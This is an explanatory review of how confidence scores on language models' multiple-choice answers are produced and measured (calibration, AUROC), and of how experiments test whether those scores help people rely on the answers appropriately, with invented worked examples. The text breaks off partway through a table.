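# Do numeric confidence scores help people rely appropriately on language models' answers to multiple-choice questions?

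## Confidence scores, multiple-choice questions and appropriate reliance

A confidence score is a number shown beside a language model's answer that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. Suppose a quiz asks which planet takes the least time to rotate once: (A) Mercury, (B) Earth, (C) Jupiter or (D) Neptune. The model answers C, and the interface shows "confidence 62%" next to it. The user then has to decide how to use that number when choosing whether to accept the answer.

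A user who knows nothing about planets should take the model's answer, since blind guessing gets only one such question in four right, and would have done well to take it even without the score. A user who half remembers that Mercury spins fastest has to weigh that memory against the score. If the 62% is accurate, the other three options share the remaining 38%, so it makes sense to stay with Mercury only if memories of that quality are right more than 62% of the time. Experiments are needed to find out whether people use scores in anything like this way. They can test whether people react to a score, whether they answer more accurately with it, and whether they rely on the model more appropriately, but evidence for one of these is not by itself evidence for the others.

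Several of the experiments take their questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test set that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Online workers without special training got 34.5% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. An ordinary participant therefore has little knowledge to check the model's answer against on most of these questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) also reports a non-negligible share of errors in a subset of the questions checked by hand, so a participant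 may occasionally be marked wrong for a sound answer.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:", compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as the model's choice. That letter's probability can also serve as a confidence score. If C gets 0.62, A 0.20, D 0.11 and B 0.07, the interface shows a confidence of 62%.

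The average confidence of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, could differ from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reported much better results. The probabilities that its largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, gave to each answer letter closely matched how often that answer was correct on MMLU and other tests, as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. Larger models did better, as did models given a few worked examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and the match. Further training on human feedback, which is used to turn a raw model into an assistant, also distorted the probabilities, but dividing the model's raw output values by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities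 largely corrected this.

All this works because the whole answer is a single token from a short, closed list. Without the options, a model might write "Jupiter", "It's Jupiter" or "Jupiter, in just under ten hours", and the probability has to spread over all of them. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compare the situation to a test on which one option is a synonym of another: a sensible model would split its probability between the two, and each would look doubtful. Length adds to the trouble, because the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a product over its tokens,

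$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and every extra token multiplies the total by a number that is at most one. On a version of MMLU without the options, Kapoor and colleagues found that even a length-corrected form of this quantity generally failed to predict whether an answer was right. Kadavath and colleagues had a way round the problem, which was to turn the written answer back into a choice. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability of A.

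Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct, and the model writes a number such as "90%". This needs no access to the model's internals and works for any kind of question. But the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that most stated scores are multiples of five between 80 and 100%.

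The remaining method is to train a model to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Kapoor and colleagues collected models' answers to questions from 16 datasets, graded each one right or wrong, and trained a small set of added weights to predict the grade. They used about 20,000 examples, but found that 1,000 were enough to beat the simpler methods. The estimate need not come from the model that gave the answer. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was better at distinguishing LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones than LLaMA-2 7B itself was.

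These scores look alike on the screen, but they can differ considerably for the same answer because they depend on the procedure as well as the model. Even a single method can give different scores when the prompt changes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took short written answers from five open models, held each answer fixed, and measured its token probability after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

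### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are well calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 70% of the answers scored 70% are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that calibration is a property of a population of answers. A single answer, such as "Jupiter" with a score of 62%, is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether the score is well calibrated.

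The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by their scores and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc the share of them that are right, and conf their mean score. Here is an invented model with 100 answers in three bins:

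| Scores in the bin | Answers | Mean score | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20 | 40% | 7 | 35% | 5 points |
| 50 to 75% | 30 | 62% | 15 | 50% | 12 points |
| Above 75% | 50 | 90% | 40 | 80% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.096. The scores are too high in every bin, by nearly ten percentage points on average, and answers that score around 62% are right only half the time. The ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers into each bin, while Kapoor and colleagues made the bins equally wide, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

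This model gets 62 of its 100 answers right. If the interface replaced its scores with 62% beside every answer, all the answers would fall into one bin. The mean score and the share of right answers in that bin would both be 62%, so the ECE would be zero. But the number wouldn't help a user tell right answers from mistakes, because it would be the same for both. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the same construction in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to warn against reporting calibration alone.

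The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is commonly measured by the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, abbreviated AUROC or AUC. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers score above it. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). A perfect score has an AUROC of 1. The constant score produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

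This calculation assumes that each of the invented model's scores equals the mean of its bin. There are 62 × 38 = 2,356 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 1,315 pairs and the same score in 716. Counting each tie as half gives (1,315 + 358) / 2,356, or about 0.71. Halving every score would not change this figure, because the order stays the same, but it would raise the ECE from 0.096 to 0.262. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, and the three-bin scores get about 0.21, compared with 0.24 for a constant 62%, despite being less well calibrated.

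Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor discrimination. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that developers can often improve calibration by rescaling the scores, whereas improving discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), recalibration cut the ECE of four models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032, but could not improve its AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60. Scores with similar calibration can also differ in discrimination. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three kinds of score had ECEs too close to tell apart, all around 0.04, yet one had more than twice the resolution (a measure related to discrimination) of the model's stated confidence. This comparison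 is imperfect because the pooled ECEs cover somewhat different questions for each kind of score.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider a score that only ranks answers less useful in deployment, because people need a number they can interpret, while Li and Steyvers base their whole analysis on discrimination. For someone who has to accept or reject a series of answers, discrimination seems more basic, since without it the score gives no reason to treat one answer differently from another. The user who half-remembers the answer about Mercury also needs calibration, because they have to weigh the model's 62% against their own memory.

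### Reliance and trust

Reliance is a behaviour, whether the user takes the model's answer or not. Trust is an attitude, which researchers often measure by asking people to rate the system on a scale. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) separates the two because earlier studies had found that higher reported trust does not necessarily bring better reliance. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

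Appropriate reliance then seems to be the absence of both overreliance and underreliance, and Ma and colleagues define it that way: people accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. Li and Steyvers ask only that people accept advice when it is *likely* to be correct. The definitions differ when, for example, a user who knows nothing about the questions receives 100 answers, each with an accurate confidence score of 62%. Following the model every time yields 62 right answers, which is the best this user can do, but a count by outcomes still records the other 38 as overreliance. Outcome-based measures such as reliance sensibility (the share of assisted questions on which the user agreed with a correct model answer or departed from a wrong one) likewise mark the user down for those 38 answers.

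Other studies call reliance appropriate if people follow the model more often when its confidence is high. Ma and colleagues object that confidence may not track correctness. They also note that in many studies that used this measure, people's reliance changed with the score without any change in their performance on the task.

### How an experiment is set up

In a one-stage design, the participant sees the question and the model's answer together, with or without a confidence score, and answers once. Kapoor and colleagues used this design in their user study. It is quick and fairly close to how people use a chatbot, but agreement is hard to interpret because a participant who chooses the same answer as the model may have known it anyway.

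In a two-stage design, participants give their own answer before seeing the model's. Ma and colleagues used this design, also known as the judge-advisor system, by having people make an income prediction, rate their own confidence, look at the AI's recommendation (with or without a confidence score) and then give a final judgement. The experimenter can see whether people switch from wrong to right, switch from right to wrong or keep their first answer. Some researchers count only the cases in which the participant's first answer differs from the model's, because only then does the participant have to choose between them. The design makes the task less natural, since people rarely commit to an answer before asking for one, and someone who has just chosen an answer may be inclined to defend it.

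Both designs need comparison groups. One group works without a model, which shows how well participants do on their own. Another sees the model's answer but no score (the answer-only condition), which shows how well they do with the answer alone. To show that the score helps, participants who see it have to outperform the answer-only group, because the answer alone could explain any improvement over people who worked without a model.

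Another group sees the answer with a meaningless score, such as a random number between 0 and 100%. If they do as well as people who see a real score, any gain over the answer-only condition came from seeing any number at all, perhaps because it made them pause, and not from the information in the score. If they do worse than people in the answer-only condition, a meaningless score is more harmful than none.

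## How accuracy and reliance sensibility are measured, and where they disagree

The obvious way to compare such groups is by task accuracy, the share of questions each participant finally answers correctly. Computing it requires only the final answers and an answer key. But two participants can reach the same accuracy even if one copied most of the model's answers and the other ignored them. Researchers have therefore added measures of reliance, some of which can rise while accuracy falls.

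### Reliance sensibility

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced reliance sensibility, which counts both agreement with right answers and departures from wrong ones. The paper mainly studies a tool that learns when to show a particular person help. In one task, people answered 60 MMLU questions, 15 each from elementary mathematics, high school biology, high school computer science and US foreign policy. The help was an answer from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The model was right on only 29% of the mathematics questions, because the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy there, and on 87 to 91% of the questions in the other subjects. Participants learned after each question whether they and the model had been right, so an attentive person could work out that the model's mathematics answers needed checking. One participant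 described checking those answers and relying heavily on the model for everything else.

Bhatt and colleagues note in a footnote that they cannot tell whether, or how much, anyone relied on the model, because they do not know what the person would have answered alone. One-stage designs usually have this problem.

An example shows how this relates to accuracy. The example and the algebra are not Bhatt and colleagues' own, but they follow from the definition. Ana, an invented participant, answers 60 four-option questions and sees the model's answer to each. The model is right on 33 and wrong on 27.

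| Model's answer | Ana's final answer | Questions | Adds to task accuracy | Adds to reliance sensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Different, so wrong | 5 | No | No |
| Wrong | The same, so wrong | 15 | No | No |
| Wrong | Different, and right | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Different, and also wrong | 5 | No | Yes |

Her task accuracy is (28 + 7) / 60, or 58.3%. Her reliance sensibility is (28 + 7 + 5) / 60, or 66.7%. The two columns differ only in the last row, so over any set of assisted questions

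$$\text{reliance sensibility} = \text{task accuracy} + \frac{\text{questions on which user and model gave different wrong answers}}{\text{all assisted questions}}.$$

With two options, the last row is always empty because anyone who departs from a wrong answer must choose the right one, so the measures coincide. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an experiment on second opinions from other people, defines appropriate reliance in the same way as reliance sensibility and says that it "effectively represents" decision accuracy. That is true of a yes-or-no decision, but not of a choice among three or more options. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, base their whole analysis on the two-option identity and note that it does not carry over to tasks with more options, where one can no longer tell from the totals which agreements and departures were correct.

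If Ana had copied the model every time, she would have scored 55% on both measures. Instead, she overruled it 17 times, which gained her seven questions, lost her five, and replaced one wrong answer with another on the other five. Her accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher than if she had always copied. Her reliance sensibility was 11.7 points higher, because that measure also counts in her favour the five questions on which she rejected a wrong answer but chose another wrong one. Rejecting those answers didn't improve her quiz score, but it might be useful in other settings, for instance if a person who doubts the model's answer can look it up.

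The gap between accuracy and reliance sensibility can't exceed the share of questions the model gets wrong. It is at most five points for a model that is right 95% of the time, but could in principle have reached 71 points on Bhatt and colleagues' mathematics questions. Bhatt and colleagues also found that participants with higher reliance sensibility had lower error rates by the end of the session (correlations of −0.47 and −0.59 for the two versions of their tool). They took this to mean that the tool worked less well for people who relied on the model inappropriately. However, some of the correlation is built in, because task accuracy is the larger part of reliance sensibility.

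### When the two measures favour opposite choices

Suppose a user knows nothing about a four-option question, and the model's answer comes with a calibrated confidence score of 40%. The user can follow the model or guess one of the other three options. The expected results are again plain arithmetic from the definitions and do not come from a study:

| Choice | Expected task accuracy | Expected reliance sensibility |
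|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 40% | 40% |
| Guess another option | 20% | 60% |

The other three options share the remaining 60%, so a blind guess among them is right 20% of the time. But departing from the model counts towards reliance sensibility whenever the model is wrong, which is 60% of the time, even if the user's own pick is also wrong. The user therefore does better on accuracy by following the model but better on reliance sensibility by departing from it.

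For a calibrated score *c*, following the model gives an expected accuracy of *c* and guessing another option gives (1 − *c*)/3. Following is better when

$$c > \frac{1-c}{3}, \quad\text{that is, when } c > 25\%.$$

For reliance sensibility, the comparison is between *c* and 1 − *c*, so following the model is better only when *c* > 50%. That threshold is the same for any number of options, whereas the accuracy threshold for a user who knows nothing is 25% with four options and 20% with five. At every score between 25% and 50%, this user can improve one measure only by worsening the other. If the score is the probability of the model's chosen letter, and the four letters' probabilities add up to 100%, it can't fall below 25%, because the chosen letter is the most probable of the four. This user then never has a reason to overrule the model for the sake of accuracy.

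A user with some knowledge has a different accuracy threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the model is right, given both the score and what the user knows, and let *q* be the probability that the user's favourite alternative is right. For accuracy, the user should follow the model when *p* is greater than *q*. For reliance sensibility, the threshold stays at 50% regardless of *q*. Since *p* and *q* cannot add up to more than one, *p* is always greater than *q* when it is above 50%. Reliance sensibility can therefore favour rejecting an answer that the user should accept for accuracy, but it never favours accepting one that the user should reject.

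If users who know nothing about the subject see 100 answers, all with a calibrated score of 40%, an interface that persuades them to reject everything below 50% would raise their reliance sensibility from 40% to 60% but cut their right answers from 40 to 20. A 50% cut-off is plausible because below it the model is more likely to be wrong than right. Participants in the study by Kapoor and colleagues reported cut-offs of their own. How much this disagreement between accuracy and reliance sensibility matters in a given experiment depends on how many answers have low scores and how much the participants know about those questions.

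### Agreement, and overreliance and underreliance apart

A simpler measure is the agreement rate, the share of questions on which the user's final answer matches the model's. It needs no answer key, so it can be computed for a system in use even when nobody knows which answers were right. However, it doesn't distinguish agreement with correct answers from agreement with wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. They are right on every question if all their overrides are of its mistakes, but on only a third if all are of its correct answers. Ana agreed with the model on 43 of 60 questions (71.7%), and someone with the same agreement rate and the same model could have had any accuracy from 26.7% to 83.3%.

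The same accuracy can also come from very different behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine adding two kinds of explanation to an AI that is right on 70% of two-option questions. Both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first lowers how often people agree with the AI from 50% to 30%, and all the answers they still follow are correct. The second raises agreement to 90%, and every override is a mistake. Judged by accuracy alone, the two explanations look equally good. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that luck plays a large part when there are few questions. A person who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and follows seven of its ten answers at random, still has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI's own accuracy.

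Separate rates of overreliance and underreliance give more detail. Ana followed 15 of the model's 27 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 55.6%, and rejected 5 of its 33 right ones, an underreliance rate of 15.2%. Reliance sensibility combines the two. If *a* is the model's accuracy, and *f*ᵣ and *f*ᵥᵥ are the rates at which a user follows its right and its wrong answers, then

$$\text{reliance sensibility} = a f_r + (1-a)(1-f_w),$$

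where *f*ᵥᵥ appears as *f*_w.

If an interface change makes people follow right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, they are no better at telling them apart, but reliance sensibility still rises as long as the model is right more than half the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, a ten-point rise in agreement raises reliance sensibility by eight points. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a case. Adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.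 The same caution applies to a confidence score that is 90% for most answers and simply makes the model look competent.

### What a first answer adds

None of these measures shows whether the model influenced anyone. To find that out, the experimenter needs to know what the user answered before seeing the model's advice, as in a two-stage design. The simplest measure that uses this initial answer is the switch rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the model's answer. Like the agreement rate, it doesn't account for who was right.

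Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the disagreements by who was right and proposed a pair of measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the questions on which the user was wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those on which the user was right at first and the model was wrong:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the model's right answer}}{\text{cases with user wrong, model right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases with user right, model wrong}}.$$

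They leave out questions where the person's first answer already matches the advice. They also think recording the first answer matters ethically, because leading someone to abandon a correct answer is different from confirming a mistake they would have made anyway.

Suppose Ana had answered alone first and got 25 questions right. Where the model was right, she had already chosen the same answer 15 times, and she switched to it in 13 of the other 18 cases. Where the model was wrong, she had been right ten times and kept her answer in seven of those cases. She had made the same mistake as the model six times and a different one 11 times, and she switched to the model's answer in six of those 11 cases. Ben, another invented participant, finishes with the same 60 answers as Ana but never changed any of his initial answers.

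| Measure | What it needs besides the final answers | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Answer key | 58% | 58% |
| Agreement rate | Model's answers | 72% | 72% |
| Reliance sensibility | Model's answers, answer key | 67% | 67% |
| Overreliance rate | Model's answers, answer key | 56% | 56% |
| Underreliance rate | Model's answers, answer key | 15% | 15% |
| Switch rate | Model's answers, first answers | 56% | 0% |
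| Relative AI reliance | Model's answers, first answers, answer key | 72% | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | Model's answers, first answers, answer key | 70% | 100% |

The model raised Ana's accuracy from 42 to 58% and did not change Ben's, but measures that use only final answers cannot distinguish the two. Bhatt and colleagues describe this limitation in their footnote. In a one-stage experiment, a comparison group without the model can show the model's average effect on accuracy, but not its effect on any one person.

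Researchers disagree on whether someone like Ana relies too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests for excessive reliance from the literature. Under the first, reliance is excessive if people accept advice more often than the system is right. Ana's is, because she agrees with the model 72% of the time and it is right 55% of the time. Under the second, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong advice more often than right advice, which Ana does not. Under the third, it is excessive if people give up a right answer for wrong advice more often than they give up a wrong answer for right advice. Ana did the former in 30% of cases and the latter in 72%, so her reliance is not excessive by that test either.

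An experiment by He and colleagues shows how much the extra detail can matter. They gave 249 people logical reasoning questions with four options, in batches of six, and the AI was right on four in each batch. Between batches, some participants went through a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Among those who had underestimated their own performance before the tutorial, agreement with the AI barely changed afterwards (68 to 70%), and neither did the switch rate (47 to 48%). Their accuracy, however, fell from 73 to 55%. Relative AI reliance fell from 68 to 45% and relative self-reliance from 72 to 30%, so they were following the AI about as often as before, but less often when it was right and more often when it was wrong. The tutorial may not have caused all of the decline. People who underestimate their score tend to have just done well, and some of them would probably have done worse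 on the next batch anyway.

Using both measures can also reveal a trade-off that a single figure would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more good advice (higher relative AI reliance) than explanations based on features of the case did. But they led people to give in to more bad advice (lower relative self-reliance) than no explanation did. The confidence intervals were wide, from almost zero to 33 points for the gain and from 1 to 25 points for the loss.

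Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and showed half of them which words had influenced the AI. Highlighting these words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance stayed at around 70%. Final accuracy was 53.9% without the highlighting and 56.3% with it, not a significant difference. Because the task had only two options, reliance sensibility would have been identical to accuracy, so it would not have shown the change in AI reliance either.

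This detail leaves less data to work with. Only 28 of Ana's 60 questions enter either measure. The model's answer matched her first answer on 21, and on the other 11 she and the model gave different wrong answers, which cannot happen when there are only two options. In each of He and colleagues' batches, the AI was wrong only twice, so one person's relative self-reliance was based on at most two questions, and the standard deviations between people were mostly above 40 points.

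People may also stick to a first answer because they gave it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains their participants' low relative AI reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues re-examined an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues and found that people who answered alone first followed the AI less and ended up less accurate than people who saw its answer at once. To avoid this effect, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answers from other people who answered the same questions without help, though this would give only an approximation.

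Most of the evidence on appropriate reliance comes from two-stage (sequential) experiments. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used a sequential design and four a concurrent one (some used both). They had excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, which probably skews these counts. They describe the field's measures as still fragmented, so two papers that both report a gain in "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things.

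### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

Every measure of appropriate reliance in the table is based on how decisions turned out, so a user can score poorly on any of them despite making the best possible decisions, as in the earlier case of 100 answers scored 62%. Even on the two-stage measures, someone who guesses first and then always switches to the model's answer when it has a calibrated score of 80% makes the best use of the model but has a relative self-reliance of zero.

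Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person might learn to spot, from random ones, which nobody can. If all of an AI's errors are random and it does better than the person on average, the person should always follow it. They cite an example from earlier research on automation in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a human 50%, so always relying on the machine would be appropriate. Their own measures are meant for tasks with many systematic errors, and they expect random errors to keep anyone from reaching 100% on both measures. But they also offer a yes-or-no definition under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. Always following the machine in the example would not meet that definition, because it would only match the machine's performance.

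*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead measures how much expected payoff people lose compared with a rational decision-maker who has the same task and information. It separates the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss caused by failing to distinguish the cases in which to follow it. By this standard, the user who follows a 40% answer on an unfamiliar question loses no expected payoff, because no other choice was more likely to be right, whereas reliance sensibility would put the same user 20 points below someone who guessed.

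The rational standard is harder to apply because the experimenter has to know the probability that the model was right in each case and what the participant could have known about the question. Calibrated confidence scores give that probability directly. By also making an assumption about what the participant could have known, the experimenter can calculate how much a score would help an ideal user.

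## What a confidence score could add in theory

For each score, the calculation uses the probability that the model's answer is right and the probability that the user's own answer is right. An ideal user knows both probabilities and chooses the answer more likely to be right. Real users will usually do worse, but the calculation shows how much room for improvement there is in an experiment.

### The ideal user

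Let *p*(*s*) be the chance that the model is right when its score is *s*, *h*(*s*) the chance that the user's own answer is right on those questions, and *w*(*s*) the share of questions with that score. The ideal user's expected task accuracy is

$$A_{\text{scores}} = \sum_s w(s)\,\max\{p(s),\,h(s)\}.$$

Without scores, and with nothing else to tell the questions apart, the user has to treat them all alike. The best fixed rule is to always follow the model or never follow it, whichever does better on average:

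$$A_{\text{fixed}} = \max\Bigl\{\sum_s w(s)\,p(s),\ \sum_s w(s)\,h(s)\Bigr\}.$$

The difference is the most the score can add. It can't be negative, because an ideal user can ignore the score, and it is zero if the better choice is the same at every score.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the rest, and its scores show which half a question belongs to. A user who is right 60% of the time on both halves would get 70% by always following the model. With the scores, this user can follow the model on the first half and keep their own answers on the second, which gives (90 + 60) / 2 = 75%. A user who is right only 40% of the time gains nothing from the scores, because the model is more accurate than they are even on its weaker half.

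The gain also depends on where the user's knowledge lies. The users in this table are all right 60% of the time overall:

| User right where the model scores 90% | User right where the model scores 50% | Best fixed rule | With scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| 65% | 55% | 70% | 72.5% | 2.5 points |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% | None |

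A confidence score helps people most when they do well on the questions the model tends to get wrong. If people and models tend to find the same questions hard, the lower rows are the realistic ones.

By this reasoning, a confidence score has little room to help people with MMLU questions. Someone with a 34.5% chance of being right on every question, which was the untrained workers' accuracy, should overrule the model only when its calibrated score is between 25%, the lowest that letter probabilities allow, and 34.5%. In practice, people know some answers and guess others, but the score makes no difference to someone who is certain or has no idea. In the example, it can change the decision only for a user whose chance of being right is between 50% and 90%. The gain therefore depends on how often people half know an answer, like the user who vaguely remembered something about Mercury.

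People who see only the model's answer can also use their own confidence, keeping the answers they feel sure of and following the model on the others. They may then be more accurate than if they always followed the model or always kept their own answers, which leaves less room for a score to improve their accuracy.

### Why discrimination can matter more than calibration

If the interface in the example showed 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 50%, the scores would be badly calibrated. A user who had learned from experience what the scores meant would still make the same choices and reach 75%. A user who took them at face value would compare 80% with their own 60%, follow the model every time and stay at 70%. Scores that are too low could reduce accuracy further. If the interface showed 55% and 20%, a user who took them at face value would never follow the model and would end up with 60%.

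If every answer came with a perfectly calibrated score of 70%, even the experienced user would be back at 70%. Nearly constant scores occur in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the model's confidence on some datasets was much the same for right and wrong answers.

Li and Steyvers, who call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", modeled how useful it is. They convert each score *c* to its log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), and assume that these form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one, centered at a lower value, for wrong answers. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is *d*. The AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a *d* of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5 and a *d* of 1 to about 0.76.

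In the simplest version, the user is right with the same probability *h* on every question. The chance that the model is right rises with its score, and at some switch point it equals *h*. The ideal user keeps their own answer below that point and follows the model above it. With *a* as the model's accuracy, this gives

$$\text{task accuracy} = h\,\bigl[a\,\Phi(r) + (1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + a\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr],$$

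$$r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(h) - \operatorname{logit}(a)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}.$$

The first term covers the questions that score below the switch point, where the user relies on their own answer. These include a share Φ(*r*) of the model's right answers and Φ(*r* + *d*) of its wrong ones. The second term covers the model's right answers above the switch point. The formula depends on the distance between the two curves but not on their positions. Adding the same amount to every log-odds value would therefore make the scores miscalibrated without changing this user's accuracy.

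Li and Steyvers then ran an experiment with 110 people. In each trial, participants watched a three-second animation of falling dots in four colours and had to say which colour was the most common (150 dots, against 100 of each of the others). They answered, rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and could then revise. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials. Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs, which differed in accuracy and discrimination.

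On average, participants were right 55% of the time before seeing the AI's answer. The third column below uses that figure in the formula. The researchers did not do this calculation themselves.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Ideal user, right 55% of the time alone | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
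| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Participants did better as discrimination improved, though they fell two to four points short of the ideal in the middle three rows. In the other rows they could slightly exceed the ideal because the groups' initial accuracy varied from 53% to 57% and because people were surer on some trials than others, which the simple formula ignores. Li and Steyvers call the last row an inversion because an AI that was right only 55% of the time, no more often than the participants, helped them more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time but had less informative scores.

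No group in the experiment saw the AI's answers without scores, so the experiment can't show whether showing a score is better than hiding it. It shows only that informative scores are better than the meaningless ones given to the group with an AUROC of 0.50. The largest effects came from an AUROC of 0.99, but *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports at most 0.60 for recalibrated stated confidence. At 0.60, the formula gives 66.4%, less than half a percentage point more than always following the AI.

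Inversions may also be uncommon among real models. Li and Steyvers tested 102 variants of older open models on reading comprehension and found that accuracy and AUROC were strongly correlated (0.84), so the more accurate model usually had the more informative scores. Inversions can't occur if the user knows nothing, because only the model's accuracy then matters. Discrimination could still help such a user if a low score led them to ask someone else.

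### When two calibrated confidences mislead

The ideal user knows how often their own answers are right at each score, which is hard to know. Suppose that a user of the 90%/50% model knows only that they are right 60% of the time overall, and compares that figure with the score. Both numbers are calibrated, and the user follows the model on its strong half and keeps their own answers on its weak half. If they are in fact right 80% of the time on the strong half and 40% on the weak half, they end up with 65% correct, five percentage points less than if they always followed the model. If the figures are 100% and 20%, they end up with 55%, which is worse than either the model or the user alone.

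*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Peng and colleagues that no fixed, non-trivial rule for combining two sources' calibrated confidences can guarantee a result at least as good as the worse source's.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, worked out what a score would need besides calibration. In their setup, a model gives the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and the user already has some confidence of their own in that answer. They assume that an increase in either confidence never makes a rational user less inclined to say yes. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which no such user can match the best possible decision rule, even though the model's scores are perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence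 rises with how often the answer is actually yes.

The following table uses the pattern from their proof, but the numbers are invented. Each of the six filled cells covers a sixth of the questions and shows the share of them whose answer is yes.

| User's own confidence in "yes" | Model's score 40% | Model's score 50% | Model's score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | | |
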